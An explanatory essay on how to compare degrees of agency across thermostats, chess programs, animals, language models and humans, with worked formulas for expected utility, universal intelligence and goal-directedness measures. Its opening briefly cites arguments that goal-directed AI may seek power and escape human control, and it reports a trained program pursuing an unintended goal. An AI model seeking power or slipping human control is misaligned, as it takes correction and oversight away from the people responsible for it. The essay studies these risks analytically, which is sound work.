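# Degrees of agency in AI systems: chess programs, animals, language models and humans compared

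## What is being asked, and the basic terms

Agency is the capacity of a system to steer outcomes toward a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives this as roughly what biologists, philosophers and complex-systems researchers all mean by the word. Many writers add that agency comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who analyse agency in terms of cause and effect, hold that a human has more agency than a fish, and a fish more than a thermostat, and few people would dispute that order.

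Chess programs are hard to rank by degree of agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) lists chess among the narrow fields in which AI is already well ahead of people. So if checkmate is the goal, a chess program is better at reaching its goal than any human. Yet few people would call it more of an agent than a crow, which can't play chess at all.

"More of an agent" has several possible meanings, so a claim that one system has more agency than another is incomplete until someone adds in what respect. If it means reaching one goal more reliably, the chess program is more of an agent than the crow, but if it means coping with a wider range of goals and circumstances, the crow is. It could also mean having more actions available, looking further ahead, or having a goal that is in any sense the system's own. MacDermott and colleagues give an example in which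 two of these meanings conflict. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, exceeds humans in coherence (it pursues the same goal in every decision) but has far fewer options to choose among.

AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could do serious harm, need an answer because several of their arguments apply only to systems with a high degree of agency. Richard Ngo notes in *AGI safety from first principles* that the argument for AI seeking power as a means to other ends holds only for systems that pursue large-scale goals even to extreme outcomes. Bengio and colleagues argue that humans risk losing control of an AI only if it combines intelligence, means of acting and goal-directedness.

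### Six cases

Six kinds of system illustrate the range of agency. A thermostat compares room temperature with a setpoint and switches the heating on or off. A chess program chooses moves, as did IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned the game by playing against itself. Among animals, a rat learns its way through a maze and a jay hides food to eat later. A language model, trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues, can answer one question and stop. The same model becomes a language-model agent when software runs it in a loop with tools, memory and instructions, so that it can act over many steps. In an example from Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a user asks such an agent for a cinema ticket, and it checks the showings, reads reviews, considers what the user likes and buys the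 ticket. On a long job, an agent may work this way for hours. An adult human can do all this and can also decide to change careers.

Writers disagree about whether a thermostat has any agency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) excludes it because, although it holds a setpoint and senses the effect of its own switching, it cannot revise anything. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) appeals to intuition, since most people would not call a device that merely reacts a true agent. Abel and colleagues are less sure that the question has a single answer. They start from four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice by the observer. For example, a thermostat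 adapts whenever the room cools if any change of output counts as adapting, but it never adapts if only a change in its rule counts. The answer matters much less if agency comes in degrees, because a thermostat with very little agency differs only slightly from one with none.

### The terms

AI textbooks define an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, a definition that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) takes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Philosophers have usually required more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception ties agency to intentional action, and the standard theory explains intentional action as behaviour that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way. This suits adult humans but is plainly too strict for simple organisms, so the encyclopedia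 also describes a "minimal agency", due to Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires only a unified entity, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal. But Barandiaran and colleagues also require that an agent maintain itself through its metabolism, so on their account a bacterium is an agent and no existing computer program is. Because these definitions differ so much, it is simplest to call a system an agent if it has any degree of agency. In this sense a jay digging up a nut is an agent, and so, barely, is a thermostat.

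A policy is the rule, explicit or learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat's complete policy is "heating on below 19 degrees, off above 21." AlphaZero's policy is far more complicated and was learned rather than written by hand, but it also maps what the system observes, a board position, to what it does, a move.

A final goal is an end that a system pursues for its own sake, as when someone climbs a hill just for the view. A subgoal, or instrumental goal, is one it pursues because reaching it helps with another. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of the capuchin monkey, which learns from its companions to crack things open with a stone. Cracking them open is a subgoal because the monkey does it to get food.

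A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system favours. For chess, let a win count 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Results are usually uncertain, so decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, ranks each action a by its expected utility, which is the utility of every possible outcome o weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Suppose a chess player assigns a utility of 1 to a win, 0 to a draw and −1 to a loss. A move that leads to a win in 50% of games, a draw in 30% and a loss in 20% has an expected utility of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A safer move that wins 40% of games and draws the rest has an expected utility of 0.4, so the player prefers it, although it wins less often. Economists call an agent rational if it acts as though it had beliefs and utilities of this kind and maximised its expected utility. The definition does not require that any such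 numbers exist inside the agent.

Planning is choosing an action by comparing the predicted results of several courses of action. A driver plans if she considers both the motorway and the coast road and takes the one she expects to be quicker, but not if she turns left out of habit. She has a policy in either case, and on most days the two policies may produce the same journey.

### Design objectives and a system's own goals

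A system can be very good at something without aiming at it. Ngo calls whatever designers or evolution selected a system to do well its design objective, and distinguishes this from the goals the system itself wants to achieve. His first example is insects, which sustain complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts. An ant doesn't need any concept of the colony's success to contribute to it. Ngo uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" for this, and applies it to image classifiers too. The design objective of a photograph classifier is accuracy, but the classifier doesn't need to represent accuracy, the purpose of the labels, or the fact that its outputs have any effect.

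An experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe shows that what a program learns can differ from its design objective. Researchers trained a program to play a video game in which it received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. During training the coin lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the program ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. The design objective was to get the coin, and the reward expressed that objective correctly, but Bengio and colleagues say the program had learned a different goal, "go to the end of the level". A sceptic could reply that it had learned no goal, only a habit of moving in one direction, and the result as they report it does not exclude this. Either way, the experiment shows that the design objective can be a poor guide to what a system will do once conditions change.

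Chess programs are harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues call a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Ngo's distinction between design objectives and goals makes that inference too quick, because winning is the program's design objective but may not be its goal. He thought that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 at a high level, were probably competent without understanding what their objectives were. How a program chooses its moves therefore seems to matter, since strength of play alone cannot show whether winning is its goal.

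Having a goal is also different from having chosen it. At a May 2026 symposium in Montreal, summarised in Facal's *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026), Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agency in the philosophical sense means pursuing one's own ends, whereas people assign AI systems theirs. That is true of most current systems, but it is a weaker reason than it seems to deny that they have goals. An employee can adopt a sales target set by a manager and pursue it with great ingenuity. Jeff Sebo warned at the same meeting against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose aims also owe much to biology and upbringing.

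### Intelligence, autonomy and consciousness

Agency is easy to confuse with intelligence, partly because one well-known definition of intelligence nearly merges them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they give it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight and simple environments count most. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. Deep Blue does very well in one of these environments and badly in nearly all the others, so its score is very low. Legg and Hutter rank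 it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and repeats that action nine times out of ten. They add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. No one can compute K exactly, so this ranking rests on argument rather than measurement. Still, it captures much of why the crow seems to rank above the chess program.

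Bengio and colleagues draw different distinctions, which are more useful for comparing systems. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge, affordances as the actions open to a system, and goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another, other things being equal. All three come in degrees and can vary separately. A classifier that only learns the probabilities in its data may hold a great deal of knowledge and favour no outcome. If its makers give one class twice the weight of another, it gains a preference without learning more about the world. Barandiaran went further at the Montreal symposium and suggested that current AI is intelligence without agency. Abel and colleagues say that the relation between intelligence and agency is not yet well understood, which seems right.

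Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without supervision. Feng and colleagues treat it as a decision that developers make, separate from what the system can do. They imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which processes large volumes of sums all day without supervision. It has high autonomy but low agency, because it can do so little. An agent with many tools that often stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The paper distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer), and the same model with the same tools can run at any of them.

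Chai and Railton, by contrast, count autonomy as one of the capacities that make up agency. They point out that AlphaZero played better as its developers removed human input. But this was independence from human examples during learning, and a program that learned entirely by itself could still need a person's approval for every move.

Consciousness here means having experiences such as pain or the sight of a colour. The definition of agency does not mention it. Tegan Maharaj argued in Montreal that the forms of agency that matter for safety and governance do not require consciousness. She said researchers can look for long-term planning or flexible behaviour, whereas consciousness has no accepted computational equivalent. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, allows that a system without consciousness might have quite demanding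 levels of agency. It also records an opposing view that genuine beliefs and desires require conscious experience. Anyone who accepts that view will deny that an unconscious machine acts intentionally, but can still agree that it steers events toward a goal and ask how well it does so.

### The classification of 1943

Modern attempts to grade machines and animals on a single scheme go back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), an essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns that would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says the essay grew out of that work and was central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The philosopher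 Richard Taylor criticized the essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* but granted that it was "highly original and provocative".

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only an object's inputs and outputs, and deliberately ignored its internal structure. They first separated active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. A roulette wheel is designed not to meet it, and a clock does not meet it because, although people build clocks for a purpose, their movement is not directed towards any particular final state.

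Purposeful behaviour can be divided by whether it uses feedback, meaning signals from the goal that correct the movement while it is under way. The torpedo uses feedback, but a snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is over before any correction could reach the muscles. Behaviour with feedback may also be predictive. A cat runs toward where the mouse will be, while an amoeba only follows the source that attracts it.

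Prediction has different orders. A cat chasing a mouse needs only the first order, because it foresees only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes the second, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. Shooting with a bow or a sling takes a higher order still. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought it likely that rats and dogs cannot manage the third or fourth order, and that this might be part of what separates humans from other mammals, but they offered no experiment to support this.

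In this scheme, a thermostat would rank with the amoeba, since it has feedback but no prediction. A chess program has no obvious place, because the orders count how many paths a system must foresee together, not how many steps ahead it looks, which is what matters in chess. The rest of the scheme consists of yes-or-no divisions. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that each division picks out a single feature arbitrarily and that the criteria are of different kinds.

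They also admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but argued that purpose is a physiological fact in at least one case, voluntary action. When a person lifts a glass of water, they said, the person selects the purpose and the muscles follow without separate commands. That may be true of people, but it is a claim about what happens inside them. A method that ignores internal structure cannot support the same claim about the torpedo, so the torpedo's purpose depends on how an observer interprets its path.

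## When a system can be said to have a goal

In Rosenblueth and colleagues' account, the torpedo's purpose depends on whoever interprets its path. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, accepted that kind of dependence and built a theory on it. He asked when it is useful for an observer to explain and predict a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, rather than which systems contain them. His main example is a chess-playing computer.

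### Three ways to predict a chess computer

A chess player can use three strategies to predict a computer opponent's next move, which Dennett calls stances. From the physical stance, she uses the state of the hardware and the laws of nature to trace the electrical input through the machine until it prints a reply. This would work in principle but take far too long, and people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns ("it won't answer because it isn't plugged in"). From the design stance, she assumes that every part works as designed and follows the program's instructions by hand to find the move. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to do this. From the intentional stance, she works out the most rational move, given the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules and the information it has about the position,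 and predicts that the computer will play it.

The intentional stance requires no knowledge of wires or code, but it has weaknesses. If a chess program has a flaw, its actual move differs from the rational one, and a weak player may not be able to find the rational move. The stance also works for animals. If a mouse sees a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without having studied mice.

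Dennett considers doubts about whether a chess computer really has beliefs and desires misplaced. His definition requires only that ascribing them lets one predict the computer's behaviour, and the predictions are the same if one speaks of an "information-store" and "goal-specifications" instead. He regards the choice of stance as a practical decision. A player can treat the computer as a rational opponent, or refuse to and accept losing to it, while a repairman can take the physical stance toward the same machine.

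He called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial", because no human or animal is just a machine for playing chess. He also held that a successful prediction from the intentional stance neither confirms nor disconfirms any account of how the system works. An observer could predict forty moves by assuming that the computer wants to win and still learn very little about how it chooses them.

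In *True Believers*, Dennett describes two opposing views of belief that apply equally well to goals. On the realist view, having a certain belief is like having a certain virus, in that it is an internal fact that observers can only try to guess. On the other view, which he calls interpretationism, having a belief is more like having style or talent.

### The queen that comes out early

Dennett also gave an example of using the intentional stance to ascribe a thought that the program nowhere represents. The designer of a chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful because an opponent can usually count on chasing that queen around the board.

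Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks what could make such a remark true, and imagines several programs it would fit. One considers its pieces in order of value, lowest first, and moves on to a more valuable piece only if it has found no acceptable move. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, so it ends up moving the queen too soon. Another has poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins says that in this case bringing the queen out is really the opponent's goal.

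Cummins also considers a program that contains the instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. He argues that even this program does not believe it should deploy the queen early. It executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. For Cummins, a belief must be represented in the system, available as a premise in reasoning, and open to assessment against evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand comes close to meeting these conditions, but its rule about the queen does not.

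The designer's remark fits all these programs because they could all play alike against strong opponents. Against a weak opponent, however, the program with poor tactics for the centre would not need to move its queen. The remark therefore summarises some games well but is risky to use for predicting others. Finding out how far it holds requires knowing the mechanism or testing the programs against many kinds of opponent.

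### Why any behaviour fits some goal

If ascribing a goal is only a way of describing behaviour, it is hard to see what would count as not having one. Consider a rock on a hillside:

1. The rock rolls down the hill along a certain path. Call it path A.
2. Let the utility function u give path A the number 1 and every other path the number 0.
3. Path A scores 1 and no path scores more, so the rock has maximised u.

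If the rock had stayed where it was, line 2 would have assigned the 1 to staying put, and line 3 would still have followed. So "the rock maximises a utility function" is true whatever the rock does, which means it can't be used to predict what the rock will do. Abel and colleagues mention an even simpler function, which gives every outcome the same number. Every system maximises this function, because no behaviour could score higher. They add that one could equally say that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

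This triviality problem affects a well-known argument that very capable AI systems will be goal-directed. Some people inferred this from coherence arguments, which hold that whatever an agent cares about, it does best to give outcomes consistent numerical values and maximise the expected total. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to the inference. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* presents his reasoning as follows. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment calls this technically sound but defends a connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the first premise with a creature that only twitches.

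### What gives the claim content

The trick in line 2 is to write the utility function after seeing the behaviour. One remedy is to require that the goal be simpler than the behaviour it explains. "Checkmate the opponent" is three words long and, together with the rules of chess, applies to every possible position. A list of the program's moves for all those positions would be far longer. The rock's utility function contains all of path A, so it is no shorter than the behaviour it describes.

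Another remedy is to attribute a goal to a system only when doing so improves predictions of its behavior. "The rock wants to get lower" is short enough, but we can already predict the rock's path and speed from gravity and the slope, so the desire adds nothing. Formal measures of goal-directedness build on comparisons of this kind.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, proposes a related condition, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers only those cases. The desire for food unites them, which justifies using it as an explanation. A thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism explains all its switching. The chess program is harder to classify because its good moves have nothing in common on the board except that they help it to win,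 but a single program produces them all.

Attributing a goal to a system is also more informative when it predicts what the system will do in new circumstances. Dennett imagines a mouse trained to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. If the bar were moved an inch further away, a mouse that had learned only the movements would take four steps and jab at empty air. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants the food will predict a fifth step. Dennett reports no trial of this, but the prediction could turn out false, whereas nothing the rock did could falsify line 3.

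Two counterexamples test these remedies. Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* raises both against the idea that a system optimises something to the extent that there would be much less of it if the system were absent or behaved at random. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but the simplicity remedy rules it out as an optimiser because "rigid object of a certain shape" is a shorter description than any goal. The liver is harder to rule out. It is complex, and if it worked very differently its owner would be dead and earning nothing, so it does about as much for his bank balance as any liver could. Still, it seems wrong to call it an optimiser of his bank balance.

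One commenter replied that the liver senses blood, not bank accounts. Another proposed that a true optimiser reaches its result in a much wider range of circumstances, including hostile ones. For example, a superintelligent bottle cap would stay on the bottle whatever people did to remove it. Both replies seem right, and they work for the same reason as the mouse's fifth step. If the owner lost his savings in a bank failure, his liver would function exactly as before.

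Filan wanted a definition that refers to the system's internal workings. He observed that anyone who has a program's source code and can compute its behaviour step by step can predict it without assuming a goal. If having a goal meant being hard to predict in any other way, the same program would have a goal from its opponent's point of view but not from its programmer's. He also wanted to recognise an optimiser before running it, which a definition based on behaviour does not allow.

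### Looking for the goal inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) used Filan's bottle cap to introduce a definition of the kind he had asked for. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called the definition very mechanistic and gave Dennett's intentional stance as an example of another approach. Accounts like Hubinger's are often called cognitive, and those that consider only what a system does are called behavioural.

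On the cognitive account, a bottle cap optimises nothing, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap itself does none. Hubinger and colleagues grant that even a brick has an objective in the behavioural sense, which is the function that assigns 1 to what the brick does and 0 to anything else. But they call this "neither interesting nor useful" to know.

An imaginary example shows why a program's internals matter for identifying its goal. A program learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same moves throughout training, so its behaviour there cannot show which one it has learned. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two goals lead to different places. Someone who could observe only the program's behaviour would have to wait for such a maze to tell which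 goal it had learned, but someone who could read the objective inside the program would know in advance.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo criticises both kinds of account. He rejects utility functions because of the triviality problem. He argues that the intentional stance works only if we already know what goals a system is likely to have, as we do for other people and familiar artifacts but not for a neural network with a trillion parameters. He also objects that behavioural accounts cannot describe a system that tries to reach a goal but does not take the best action.

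His objection about imperfect systems is too strong as applied to Dennett, who discusses them at length. When a prediction fails, Dennett's observer first revises what she thinks the system knows or how it weighs its goals, and only later doubts its rationality. If she keeps finding flaws, she switches to the design stance. But imperfect performance can still make a system's goal hard to identify. A chess player who loses every game may be a bad player who wants to win or a good one who wants to lose, and the losses fit both descriptions. To decide between them, an observer would have to know how the player chooses moves or see how it plays when the stakes change.

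Ngo calls Hubinger and colleagues' definition promising but doubts that "explicit representation" is clear enough, and asks what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. He also objects that the definition covers gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network a little at a time to reduce its errors, along with planners such as humans. He proposes grading systems on several cognitive abilities instead.

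Readers of the essay defended both of the accounts Ngo criticises. One argued that real goals compress behaviour, so there are relatively few of them and the intentional stance can be useful even for neural networks. He agreed that the stance provides no way to calculate how goal-directed a system is, but suspected that Ngo's list of abilities also relies, less openly, on representing an objective. Ngo answered that his version requires a system to represent the value of its choices, but said he did not know how much of an improvement this was.

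Humans do not clearly fit the cognitive definition. Presumably no part of the brain encodes a function that the rest of it maximises, and people do much from habit or imitation. Hubinger and colleagues still treat human brains as optimizers, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. In a simple game with chests and keys, a small neural network can learn to head for the nearest key without doing any explicit search. So search is good evidence of a goal, but a system that does not search may still have one.

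### Goals that a system generates for itself

People choose a thermostat's setpoint and a chess program's objective. One school of philosophers and biologists holds that this disqualifies both as agents. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, sets three conditions for agency.

The first is individuality, which means that the system must maintain its own boundary with its surroundings. They argue that if an observer has to draw the boundary, then the observer is an agent whose own boundary needs explaining, and so on without end.

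The system must also be the active source of what it does, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. Measuring the energy it spends is not enough, because a gliding bird spends very little and is still acting. Nor are statistics of who influences whom, because a diver and a person who has fallen off a cliff drop in almost the same way. The difference is that the diver brought the fall about, which Barandiaran and colleagues express as follows:

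dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and environment alike. The last equation treats them differently, because the system's own state changes one of the conditions, p, during some period T. The diver's muscles change such a condition when they take her from solid ground into free fall.

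Finally, the system must generate a norm by which its activity can succeed or fail. Planets do not meet this condition because they cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they do not succeed or fail by any norm she generates, so they are not actions. When a cat warms her kitten, she meets its needs, but she is the one acting.

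A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets every condition. Its metabolism produces its parts and its membrane, it controls its own movement by changing how its flagella rotate, and sugar is good for it because without nutrients it would fall apart. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) says that in such systems goals take the place of equilibria. Unlike a rock that comes to rest at the bottom of a hill, a bacterium must stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings to remain alive.

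For Barandiaran and colleagues, metabolism is only the clearest example of self-sustaining organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a requirement, but they state that life is sufficient and not necessary for agency, and allow for other kinds of self-sustaining organisation, such as networks of habits. Their conditions therefore do not exclude machines in principle.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the conditions to language models and concludes that they fail two and only partly meet the other. A language model does not produce or maintain itself, and it is unclear whether the system is the network, the text passing through it, or the hardware. Its norms come from an error function that its developers chose. It is not fully the source of its actions because it waits for a prompt, although feeding its own output back to it and adding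 memory and tools bring it closer to meeting this condition. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that the verdict depends on the theory. If minds are systems that draw inferences from representations of the world, they say, it is difficult to deny that language models are agents.

Part of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is that a model does not notice its mistakes unless prompted. This argument is now weak because, as they mention, developers train models to check their own reasoning. Their stronger argument is that nothing is at stake for the model. But it is not clear why a norm has to grow out of self-maintenance. People die for causes, and the usual answer, that they are maintaining an identity made up of habits and commitments, stretches the idea of self-maintenance a long way. Barandiaran and colleagues also accept that social norms can begin outside a person and become her own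 once she internalises them and succeeds or fails by them. One could say that a language model internalises norms during training, but its successes and failures seem to have no consequences for it, because after training a wrong answer leaves the model unchanged.

### Whether the answer is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues take their four conditions largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, but make each one depend on a choice by the observer. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

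The observer must choose a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The boundary of a learning program can include its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and this choice can even change which policy is best for it. To decide whether the system is the source of its actions, the observer must choose which variables to include in a causal model, and in some cases the system is an agent under one plausible choice but not under another. The observer also needs a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". Finally, the observer must decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

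Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. They give good reasons to think that for many systems at least two plausible frames yield different answers. But a choice is arbitrary only if there is no reason to prefer one option, and they themselves suggest, following Dennett, that an observer could choose the frame that predicts or explains the most. They say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, which is a much weaker claim than that none are.

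The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where an answer can depend on the frame without being arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Abel and colleagues do not yet have such a rule for agency, because they leave the mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

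Barandiaran and colleagues offer what they call an objective criterion for the boundary, at least. A process belongs to the system if it depends on other processes in the network and others depend on it. By this criterion, Bohr's stick is not part of the person, because it would last just as well without her. Adopting the criterion is a choice too, as Abel and colleagues could answer, but people also had to choose a definition of temperature, and nobody concludes that a patient's temperature is arbitrary.

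A comparison between two systems therefore has to use the same frame for both. If one system has more agency than another in every frame that anyone has reason to use, as a human plausibly does compared with a thermostat, their order is secure. The order of the chess program and the crow changes with the frame, so it is not secure.

### Whether a chess program wants to win

Bengio and colleagues count winning as a chess program's goal. Dennett would too, and he would dismiss the question of whether the program really wants to win. Hubinger and colleagues would call the program an optimizer only if it searches through possible moves for those that score best, however well it plays. Winning is then its goal if that is what the scores represent. Ngo doubts that AlphaStar understood its objective, and the same doubt naturally applies to chess programs that learned to play in a similar way. By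 the standard of Barandiaran and colleagues, the program does not want anything, because people decided what counts as success and the program's continued existence does not depend on how it plays.

Much of this disagreement arises because people use the word "wants" for different purposes. For an opponent who needs to predict a program's moves, "it wants to win" is a short and useful description. It is also testable, since it would be false of a program that regularly threw away won games. For someone who needs to know what the program will do in untested conditions, the mechanism matters more, because the program may have learned something that only coincided with winning in the games it played. Someone else may ask whether losing is bad for the program, which can't be determined by examining its moves or its search. But a system can steer outcomes toward a goal whether or not failure is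 bad for it. In that sense, a program that searches for winning moves has the goal of winning, although people gave it that goal and the goal concerns only the game.

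## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

An observer has good reason to say that a program wants to win if this predicts its moves better than a rival description does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned that comparison into a calculation. They consider two hypotheses about a system: either it is an "agent", which acts to reach some goal, or it is a "device", which merely follows a rule from inputs to outputs. Suppose the observer starts out thinking these equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, then gives:

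P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

To find P(actions | agent), the observer lists the goals the system might have, works out how probable its actions would be under each goal, and takes a weighted average of those probabilities. P(actions | device) is the same kind of average over possible rules. Shorter descriptions get more weight, at least in the general version of the theory, so a contrived goal like the rock's "take path A" gets almost no weight.

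Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is a device because, as with the rock on the hillside, physics already predicts its path. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat if the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that can propose a move without searching ahead, counts as an agent because a mechanical description of it is mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network does none of the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer.

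One experiment formally compared an agent hypothesis with a device hypothesis for a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters chose the triangle's path. The agent hypothesis covered four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. The device hypothesis covered every rule that picks a move from the previous move and the contents of the next square, more than 100 trillion rules.

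| Path | Better hypothesis | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 900 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The two balloon paths show that these odds do not measure a degree of goal-directedness. The triangle went to the magenta balloon as efficiently as possible and wasted thirty steps on the way to the blue one, yet the odds that it was an agent were about a hundred times higher for the blue path. The blue balloon was harder to reach, so reaching it at all was stronger evidence of a goal. The odds are also limited because the formula compares only two hypotheses. Neither explained the random path well, but one of them still had to be rated more likely.

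The result also depends on which goals the observer includes. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The device hypothesis explained this better than any single fixed goal did, but the agent hypothesis explained it far better once Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change partway. On another path, the triangle followed the walls, and the device hypothesis was the better explanation. The agent hypothesis could not explain this path as wall avoidance because "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals.

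A deeper difficulty in the general theory is that description length can never favour the agent hypothesis by more than a fixed amount. Any agent can also be described as a device that includes a program for computing the best action for any goal, and that program adds only a fixed length to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

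MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed measuring how goal-directed a system is by its maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. This is how much better an observer can predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can go either way. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time.

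1. Write the suspected goal as a utility function. Here the mouse gets 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it does not.

2. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at each level of success. Many policies could produce the same level, so MacDermott and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which means the most random one. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its rate of success. For a single choice, these policies all have the form

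   P(a) = e^(β × EU(a)) / Σ e^(β × EU(a′))

   where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a and the sum covers all the available actions. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it takes the better action. For the cheese, the formula gives P(toward) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).

3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. The measure of a prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse then did, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and worse ones are negative. The best β here is ln 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. Its score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

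4. Subtract the score of a random guess, which is ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, because a very large β predicts it perfectly and 0 + 0.69 = 0.69. A mouse that chooses at random has a MEG of 0. When a system makes several decisions, the gains in prediction add up:

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln P_β(action) − ln(1/n))]

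The sum is over the decisions, n is the number of actions available at each decision, and the average is over the situations the system actually meets.

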